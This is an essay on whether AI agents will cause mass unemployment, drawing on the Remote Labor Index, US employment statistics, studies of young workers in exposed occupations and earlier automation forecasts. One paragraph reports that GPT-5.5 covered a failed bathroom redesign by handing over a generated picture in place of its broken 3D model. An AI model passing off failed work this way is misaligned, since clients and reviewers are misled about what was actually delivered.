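Exam scores are a poor test of the first premise because taking exams isn't paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had already completed. One project is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, half of the 240 projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

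| Date | Best agent | Share of projects done to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the November figure, which is from Anthropic's own comparison. The best score has doubled about every three months, which can't go on for long because two more doublings would take it past 100%.

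Some of the early rise came from better test conditions. At first each agent could spend up to $30 per project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The latest jump, from Claude Opus 5.5's score of about 21%, is also unusually large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, points out that Fable 5.2 hardly improves on Opus 5.5 in some other tests and does worse in a few. Still, an agent that can complete two in five of these projects is far ahead of anything available a year earlier.

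In contrast to METR's findings, longer projects weren't harder for the agents tested in July. The agents couldn't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Workers therefore can't assume that their jobs are safe because the work takes a long time.

The agents' failures were sometimes deceptive. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 made a malformed 3D model and delivered an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of the model. When the researchers tried replacing the human judges with an AI, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.25%. Someone who knows the trade still has to do the work of checking the files.

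The index leaves out physical labour, direct contact with clients, and anything that takes months to evaluate. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the projects are well defined and self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI can replace a whole profession. A freelancer's client has already worked out what to ask for, whereas much of an office job is finding that out.

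Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work come closer to an office job, and even Fable 5.2 fell short of the standard for employees. In October, six models tried 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. A well-written article with a wrong conclusion may be worthless, so this figure doesn't mean the models finished 65% of the tasks.

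Most work has no such test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 AI benchmarks to the 18,797 tasks in the American government's list of what people do at work, and finds that they cover 924, or about 5%. AI may well be able to do many of the other tasks, but nobody has measured whether it can. Mollick (2026) also observes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. The first premise is therefore well supported for a growing part of digital work, but mostly untested for other work.

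AI can put people out of work without taking over their whole job. If AI did four fifths of each of five bookkeepers' work, one of them could do the rest, unless demand for bookkeeping grew a lot.

### What AI costs, and who uses it

Even when each attempt is cheap, failed attempts can make an acceptable result expensive. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 allowed on every project in July, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, because more than five attempts failed for every success. Freelancers charged an average of $633. The actual cost was lower because most projects didn't reach the limit, but the client would also have had to inspect all the failures.

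This comparison is changing quickly. With the same spending, a success rate of 41.3% would lower the cost to about $363. Fable 5.2 also costs less to run than its predecessor, at $8 per million fragments of text it reads and $40 per million it writes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The second premise will probably hold wherever the first does, except in work where mistakes are expensive or hard to spot.

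Estimates of how fast firms are adopting AI depend on what counts as adoption. SIEPR cites a Census Bureau survey in which about 20% of American firms use it. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, gives a figure of 78% from an international survey of executives. Large firms adopt AI sooner, so a survey that gives more weight to big employers will produce a higher number. Most firms that use AI confine it to one or two parts of the business or use it infrequently. Only 5% of the firms in the Census data reported any effect on employment, and as many reported gains as losses.

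SIEPR compares this with the personal computer. Firms bought PCs in the 1980s, but the gains didn't show up in productivity figures until the late 1990s, after firms had reorganised and retrained their staff. Firms may need less reorganisation to adopt an agent that can use existing software. But slow adoption would only postpone the losses, so the third premise mostly concerns their timing.

### When cheaper work means more jobs

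Suppose AI halves the labour needed to produce something, and the price halves too. Customers then buy 2^e times as much, where e is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. Each unit takes half as much labour, so employment changes by a factor of 2^e ÷ 2, or 2^(e − 1).

| Elasticity of demand (e) | Quantity sold | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 41% | Down 29% |
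| 1 | Doubles | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Up 183% | Up 41% |

Automation has both increased and reduced employment in textiles. In the 19th century, machines eliminated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of American weavers grew, according to the economist James Bessen. Most people had owned few clothes and bought more when they could afford to. Once they had enough, demand responded less to price, and further automation reduced employment. People may still want far more software as it gets cheaper, but they are unlikely to want many more tax returns.

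The formula favours the optimists because it assumes that the price falls by the same proportion as the labour per unit. If wages are half of the cost, halving the labour per unit cuts the price by just 25%. Employment then falls by 23% even with an elasticity of 1.5, and saving the jobs would require an elasticity of about 2.4. Customers gain nothing if the firm keeps the savings as profit.

Looking at one industry at a time favors the pessimists, because it leaves out the jobs that can move to industries AI hasn't touched. If AI makes accounting cheaper, for example, a restaurant can spend the savings on another cook.

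A more serious problem is that the formula applies only while some human work remains. With an elasticity of 1.5, cutting the labour needed per unit to a tenth would more than triple employment, but cutting it to zero would eliminate it, however much customers bought. Going from an AI that does 90% of a job to one that does all of it could therefore matter more to workers than all the earlier progress.

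Small freelance jobs may have reached that point already. Upwork says AI has hurt demand for contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (2026). Clients who would once have paid someone to write a product description now do it themselves with a chatbot. They may be producing more descriptions than ever, but they don't hire freelancers to write them. Writing projects on the platform fell by 32% in 2025 and translation projects by 20%. AI isn't the only possible cause, because postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories.

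### Finding another job

The unemployment rate depends on the share of workers who lose their jobs each month, s, and the share of unemployed people who find work, f. The rate stops changing when as many people lose jobs as find them, which happens when it equals s ÷ (s + f). If s is 1.5% and f is 30%, the rate settles at 4.8%, not far from the 4.03% that Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, gives for the United States in November.

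If people took twice as long to find work, so that f fell to 15%, unemployment would rise to 9.1%. If the rate of job loss also doubled, to 3%, unemployment would reach 16.7%, with most of the rise coming within a year. That is close to Amodei's 20%, but for that to happen, AI would have to displace an extra 1.5% of workers every month, or roughly 18% a year.

The same formula shows how much the speed of displacement matters. In this table, AI eliminates half of today's jobs at a steady pace, on top of the usual job losses.

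| Time AI takes to eliminate half of today's jobs | Unemployment if 30% find work each month | Unemployment if 15% do |
|---|---|---|
| It never does | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 20 years | 5.4% | 10.2% |
| Five years | 7.2% | 13.5% |

Halving the rate at which unemployed people find jobs would raise unemployment more than eliminating half of all jobs over five years. This is the best reason not to infer from "AI will take half of all jobs" that "half of us will be unemployed". But the rate at which people lose jobs can affect the rate at which they find them. Unemployed people find work at a rate of 30% a month only if employers keep creating vacancies, and a million displaced office workers would be competing for the same ones.

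Some would also have to change occupation. In a 1993 study of Pennsylvania workers, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that experienced employees who lost their jobs at struggling firms were still earning about 25% less several years later. Official statistics would count most such workers as employed.

Driving and other gig work has been a fallback for people who can't wait for a better job, but AI may make it harder to find. Uber has warned that robotaxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run", according to The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026). Beginners may also struggle to find freelance work. Huxiu reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

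Governments can help with the transition, so the seventh premise is weak if it means they will do nothing. When American unemployment jumped to almost 15% in April 2020, Congress had already added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Cutting interest rates or increasing public spending also encourages firms to expand, but this creates few jobs if firms can expand by running more AI. Governments would then have to share out the income from AI, for example by taxing its owners and paying everyone else. An economy with AI that capable could afford this, but the owners might have enough political power to block it.

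### If AI were better at everything

Many economists think people would still have work even if AI outperformed them at every task. The argument goes back to David Ricardo, who explained in 1817 why a country can gain from trade even if its partner makes everything more efficiently. The gain depends on comparative advantage, meaning who gives up less by doing a task.

An AI might be able to write 100 reports an hour or design ten gardens, while a person can write one report an hour or design half a garden. The AI is far faster at both. But designing a garden takes it six minutes, in which it could write ten reports. The same garden takes a person two hours, in which they could write only two. If the person designs the garden and the AI spends its six minutes writing, they produce the same garden and eight more reports than if they swapped tasks.

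The economist Noah Smith argued in 2024 that well-paid jobs could remain plentiful. His argument depends on AI time being scarce. As long as there aren't enough chips for AI to do everything worth doing, it makes sense to leave some tasks to people.

Comparative advantage guarantees that some exchange would benefit both sides, but the worker's pay may not cover the rent. Suppose an AI can design a garden in six minutes and a person needs two hours. A client will not pay the person more than six minutes of AI time would cost. If an hour of AI costs $300, that is $30 for two hours' work, or at most $15 an hour. If competition and new chip factories bring the cost of AI down to $30 an hour, the person can earn at most $1.50 an hour.

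Cheap AI would also make many things cheaper, so $1.50 might buy more than it does now. But AI can't make more land in London, and data centres compete with households for electricity. If housing and energy prices stay high while wages fall, people could be worse off even though the economy produces far more.

An employer may also decide not to offer the job at all, because training a worker, checking the work and providing a workplace would cost more than the work is worth. A minimum wage above $1.50 would make the job illegal. In either case, people would become unemployed or leave the labour force instead of working for very low pay.

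People who warn that AI will cause mass unemployment often compare workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about three million by 1960. They could still pull a cart, but their work no longer covered the cost of their feed and stables. People are better placed than horses because they can vote, own shares in AI companies and hire each other. Some customers will also insist on a human nurse or teacher even if a machine is better. No improvement in AI would take those jobs away, though nobody knows how many there would be.

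### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

Optimists and pessimists disagree most about the fifth premise. Someone can accept that AI will soon take over most of today's tasks cheaply and still expect full employment after a few difficult years, provided that new tasks keep appearing for people to do. If AI takes the new tasks as well, displaced workers have fewer jobs to move into each year, and retraining only prepares them for occupations that AI is about to take over.

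The historical evidence favours the optimists. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had occupations that didn't exist in 1940. So far, people are also getting some of the new work that AI creates. A joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, summarised in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, found that clients are asking for AI in more kinds of projects. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed-price budgets for AI-related projects were about 52% higher than for similar work, and hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours, but the hourly rates on offer were only 1.5% higher. This suggests more work for people at about the same hourly pay, though it doesn't show how many freelancers lost other work.

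Pessimists answer that past machines left new tasks to people for a long time. A power loom could weave but couldn't learn to repair looms, so people did each new task until somebody invented a machine for it. A general-purpose model can attempt a new task as soon as someone thinks of it. If the model does it well enough, the task may never become a job for people.

The Remote Labor Index could help settle this if its designers added kinds of projects that first appeared on Upwork in the past year. If agents did much worse on those than on familiar work, people would still have a head start in new kinds of work, and the optimists' case would be stronger. If agents did equally well on both, the record since 1940 would be a poor guide to the next 20 years.

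## What employment data show so far

The United States did not have mass unemployment at the end of 2026. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, down from the 4.6% that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported for a year earlier in *The Employment Situation* (2025). But employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*.

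The two figures come from different surveys. BLS asks employers how many people are on their payrolls, and asks households who is working or looking for work. A loss of 6,000 jobs is too small to distinguish from no change, because the sampling error is more than 100,000 in either direction. BLS also revises its early estimates. It has cut its estimate of new jobs in September from 60,000 to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

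### Why unemployment fell without new jobs

The unemployment rate generally leaves out anyone who hasn't looked for work in the past four weeks, so it can fall when people stop looking. The American labour force shrank by 178,000 people in November and by a million over the year. If all of that million had wanted jobs but given up looking, counting them as unemployed would put the rate at about 4.6%, the same as a year earlier. Hidden unemployment could, in principle, explain the rate's entire fall over the year.

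Gould writes in *A weakening labor market* that the unemployment rate fell for the "wrong" reasons, since the share of people with jobs didn't rise in November. She told Marketplace (*Unemployment falls to 4% — but not because there’s more jobs*, 2026) that some people have given up looking for work and others may not be entering the labour force because they see no opportunities.

Wolfers (2026), in *No, Unemployment Isn’t Falling Because Workers Are Giving Up*, looks at people aged 25 to 54, most of whom have finished their education and not yet retired. The share of them with a job has hardly changed since 2023, and he concludes that most of the fall in participation comes from an ageing population. This is good evidence that people in mid-career aren't giving up on work in large numbers. But this age range leaves out people under 25, who would probably be the first to suffer if AI were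 replacing entry-level work. Wolfers says employment rates in other groups are mostly flat too, though a flat rate for young people as a whole could mask declines in particular occupations.

Immigration has also fallen sharply, and the government has deported many people. More than a quarter of a million women have left the labour force since January, Marketplace reports. Jasmine Tucker of the National Women's Law Center partly blames a shortage of childcare places, since many childcare workers are immigrants.

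A country with fewer workers needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Wolfers (2026), in *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*, compares estimates of how many jobs the economy must add each month to do so. The number used to be about 100,000. Current estimates range from slightly below zero, by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, to 77,000, by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. Job growth has averaged 47,000 a month over the last three months, so unemployment should be rising if the Kansas City estimate is right and falling if the Dallas estimate is.

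A shrinking labour force could even cause automation. Joe Brusuelas of the consulting firm RSM expects companies that can't find workers to use technology instead. If he is right, AI use could rise as the labour force shrinks even if AI has not driven anyone out of it. Heavy investment in AI is also creating some jobs, and helped manufacturers add 13,000 in November.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

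National totals can't separate AI's effect from these other causes, so researchers compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning the share of their tasks that AI could do or is already doing. If AI is replacing people, employment should fall in the more exposed occupations relative to the rest.

The best-known comparison, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. It covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, based on an earlier study's ratings of how much a language model could speed up each task. Software development and customer service are among the most exposed.

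| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the sample | Up 6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | Up 4% |
| Aged 35 to 49, two most exposed fifths | Up about 10% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | Down about 11% |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | Up about 10% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no economy-wide displacement. Experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI did about as well as those in other occupations, but young workers did worse. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. There would have been 110 if employment in exposed occupations had grown as fast as in the others, so the shortfall was 19%.

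That doesn't mean 19% of these workers lost their jobs, partly because the shortfall counts some people twice. If programming and nursing would each have employed 100 young workers, but ten graduates become nurses instead of programmers, programming has 90 and nursing has 110. That is a shortfall of 18%, although everybody has work. This seems to be part of what happened, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%. But employment grew in every older age group, so young people have still fallen behind.

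Most of the change comes from reduced hiring. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones. If firms had been replacing junior staff with AI, that rate should have risen.

AI appears to account for more of the decline when occupations are sorted by how people use it. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use Claude to do tasks for them, rather than to help with their own work. It also fell most in states with the highest Claude use per worker. The gap has kept growing, from 15% in data through July 2025 to 19% in data through June 2026.

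### Reasons to doubt the 19%

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, say they cannot tell how much of the gap AI caused. One reason for caution is that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was already falling, relative to the least exposed jobs, before ChatGPT appeared. This relative employment rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic boom and were over by about November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, so the end of the boom can't easily explain the 19% gap, which is measured from that month. But the earlier rise and fall show that employment in these jobs can change a lot for reasons unrelated to generative AI.

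Adjusting for education changes the result more. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the relative decline from 18 points to 9, which is barely distinguishable from zero. If something other than AI has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the lower figure is the better estimate. But if AI hurts graduates because it is good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate.

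The most serious doubt about the result is that it may not hold outside ADP's customers, which are mostly larger firms. In the ADP sample, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it fell by only 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the government weights its survey may explain some of the difference. Young people may also have found similar jobs at small firms that the ADP sample misses. The national shortfall is therefore probably well below 19%, though the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

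Other researchers propose different causes. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the fall in hiring could be explained by rising interest rates, which began to climb in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the ADP result, but the sensitivity estimates come from rate changes before 2020 and may not capture the effect of later ones on office work. Lambert and Schindler blame remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. In their data, from online professional profiles and job advertisements, accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link with AI. In the ADP data, the same adjustment reduces the decline only from 18 points to 15.

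Rodgers and Kassens, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, suggest an even simpler explanation. When firms neither hire nor fire, workers keep their jobs and people leaving university can't get one. This fits the general fall in hiring very well, but it doesn't explain as easily why the youngest workers' prospects depend on whether people in their occupation use AI to automate tasks or to assist with them.

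### What other studies could detect

Anthropic's March 2026 study measured unemployment rather than missing jobs. It compared people in the quarter of occupations where Claude already does the most work with the 30% of workers whose tasks hardly appear in records of Claude's use. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates has barely changed since ChatGPT was released.

The smallest effect the study could reliably detect was about one percentage point. The exposed group is a quarter of the labour force, or roughly 43 million people, so AI could have put about 400,000 of them out of work without the study detecting it. The study could have detected what Anthropic calls a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", a doubling of the exposed group's unemployment from 3% to 6%. It therefore rules out a disaster for office workers up to early 2026, but not a smaller problem.

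Anthropic also found that young people were starting jobs in exposed occupations about 14% less often than in 2022, a barely statistically significant result. Those who weren't hired may have stayed in other jobs or returned to education. According to TechInformed, the chart of this result originally had its labels reversed, and the company corrected it on 8 March.

Unemployment figures by occupation can miss young people who are struggling to enter jobs exposed to AI. In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco of the Dallas Fed give the example of a computer science graduate who can't find work as a programmer. If the graduate used to work in a café, the government's household survey counts them as an unemployed café worker, because it records unemployed people under their last job. Atkinson and Yamco therefore looked at what young people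 do when they enter the labour market. The share of 20- to 24-year-olds working in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025, mainly because fewer people were going straight into such jobs. Even if everyone missing from those jobs were unemployed, the national unemployment rate would be only 0.1 percentage points higher.

Job postings have fallen too. Dodini and Smith, in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, studied Texas, where two thirds of surveyed firms use AI. By early 2025, occupations with a 10-percentage-point higher share of tasks that AI could automate had about 8% fewer postings than otherwise expected. Their estimates imply that AI reduced total online postings in Texas by 2.6% in 2025. They compared occupations within the same industry, so a slump in the technology industry can't explain the result.

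Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They could rule out average effects larger than about 1% up to 2024. This evidence is more direct than the American comparisons because the researchers knew who used AI. It doesn't contradict the American studies, which also found little effect on people who already had jobs. The Danish data end before AI agents could do much office work.

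Wage data are difficult to interpret. Average weekly pay in the American industries most exposed to AI has risen by 8.5% since autumn 2022, compared with 7.5% nationwide, according to Dallas Express. Fortune (2026) reports that J. Scott Davis of the Dallas Fed argues simple automation should have reduced both wages and employment. He thinks AI makes experienced workers more valuable while replacing the textbook knowledge that beginners offer.

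But average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose a firm employs eight senior staff on $120,000 and two juniors on $60,000. If one junior leaves and the firm doesn't replace them, average pay rises by about 5%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoided this problem by following people who stayed at the same firm. These workers' base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, whatever their age. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which could change the result for highly paid workers.

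### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Company announcements sound much more dramatic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts the November total at 75,321, up 71% from October. According to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), employers blamed AI for 20,992 of those cuts, or 28%, more than 16 times as many as in October.

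The number of announced job cuts can rise sixteenfold in a month because it depends on what a few large companies announce. Some of the planned cuts take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to cut its supply chain staff by 20% to 30% by 2030 through automation. Counting all of those cuts in the month of the announcement makes that month look worse for workers than it was.

From January to November, employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts, 160% more than in the same months of 2025. That is about 13,000 a month, while employers usually lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Total announced cuts fell by 41% over the year, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). These figures imply that cuts for all other reasons fell by about half.

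Companies may be blaming AI for some of those ordinary cuts because it makes them look modern, whereas blaming weak sales would mean admitting to a problem. Other companies may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity, so the count could be too high or too low. Employers can also be sincere but mistaken. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, then began recruiting people again in 2025 because the quality of service had suffered.

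The announcements deserve more weight when other records support them. In November, more of them came from consumer goods makers and insurers, which would be important if payroll data later showed experienced staff leaving those industries faster than others. Hyman and colleagues studied unemployment insurance claims in California and found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs. This is more worrying than the hiring slowdown because it concerns people who already had work.

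### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". They asked experts to judge whether machines could do 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. About 144 million Americans had jobs at the time, and by October 2026 163.6 million did (BLS, 2026).

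Their longest deadline is still seven years away, and they estimated what machines could do, not how many people would lose their jobs. They were right about some occupations, such as telemarketing, which has shrunk a lot. But they gave accountants and auditors a 94% chance of automation, and the United States had more of them a decade later. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn redid the estimate using the tasks individual workers reported doing. They put only 9% of American jobs at high risk, because most people in occupations rated automatable also did things machines couldn't.

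Forecasts about offshoring were similarly mistaken. The economist Alan Blinder estimated in the 2000s that companies could move roughly a quarter of American jobs abroad. Anthropic notes that employment in most of those jobs was still growing at a healthy rate a decade later.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would be better at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed and AI now reads many kinds of scan well, but American hospitals were still struggling to fill radiology posts in 2025. Radiologists also consult with other doctors and carry out procedures, and hospitals order more scans than they used to. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and got the timing wrong.

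All three forecasts were more accurate about what employers could do than about what they would do, and the gap between the two is still large. In its study, Anthropic rated 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations as ones a language model could speed up, but found Claude doing only 33% of them. Still, a few famous failures don't prove that the next forecast will fail. None of those earlier technologies could attempt as wide a range of tasks as an AI agent can, and people remember the wrong predictions about radiologists better than the correct ones about telemarketers.

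In May 2025, Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That period ends in May 2030. Unemployment has fallen slightly since he made the forecast. For the rate to reach even 10% by the deadline, the number of unemployed Americans would have to grow by about 10 million, or nearly 250,000 a month from now.

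His claim about entry-level jobs is closer to what has happened, but actual losses are still far smaller. If young people's employment in exposed occupations kept shrinking at its average pace since 2022, it would be about 22% below its starting level by May 2030. The decline would have to speed up sharply to reach half. Fable 5.2's recent jump in paid freelance projects is one reason to think that could happen, but employers have had the model for only a few weeks.

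### The first signs of mass unemployment

Weak hiring of young people is the sign that has already appeared, but it has other possible causes and can continue for years without mass unemployment. The first strong sign would be a lasting rise in layoffs of experienced workers in exposed occupations, who also took longer to find new jobs. Employment in less exposed work, such as building and nursing, would have to hold up. That would distinguish the pattern from an ordinary recession, when builders and factory workers are usually among the first to lose their jobs, and from the pandemic, when less exposed workers suffered most.

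| Measure | Warning sign | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Experienced workers also struggle to get jobs in exposed occupations | Clear relative decline only among young workers |
| Layoffs | Job losses rise in exposed occupations and stay high | No general rise, with a possible exception among Californian graduates |
| Wages | People who stay in exposed jobs fall well behind others | Small differences in base pay |
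| Participation | Fewer people aged 25 to 54 are working or looking for work | Share with a job flat since 2023 |

Layoffs would probably show up in the data first. The government publishes new claims for unemployment benefits every week, within days of filing, though most of the published figures don't give occupations. The national unemployment rate comes out about a week after each month ends, with the next figures due on 8 January 2027. Falling wages would take longer to appear because employers seldom cut the pay of existing staff. A rise in the number of people who have stopped looking for work would also take longer, because people who lose their jobs usually search for a while before giving up.

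How quickly people would notice AI eliminating jobs depends on how fast the jobs disappeared. If AI suddenly began eliminating jobs fast enough to remove half of them in five years, unemployment would rise by about 0.8 percentage points in the first month, well above the roughly 0.2 points that sampling error can produce. If the same loss took 20 years, unemployment would rise by only 0.2 points in the first month. Researchers would then need several months of data to see that unemployment was rising, and might need a year or more to show that AI was responsible.

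A slow decline in entry-level hiring would be the easiest to miss. The ADP team now updates its main results every month, which will show whether the gap spreads from 22-year-olds to people in their thirties. Official surveys could help by recording what unemployed graduates studied and what work they are looking for, as well as their last job. They could then identify a computer science graduate who wants to be a programmer, even if that person's last job was in a café or they had never had a job.
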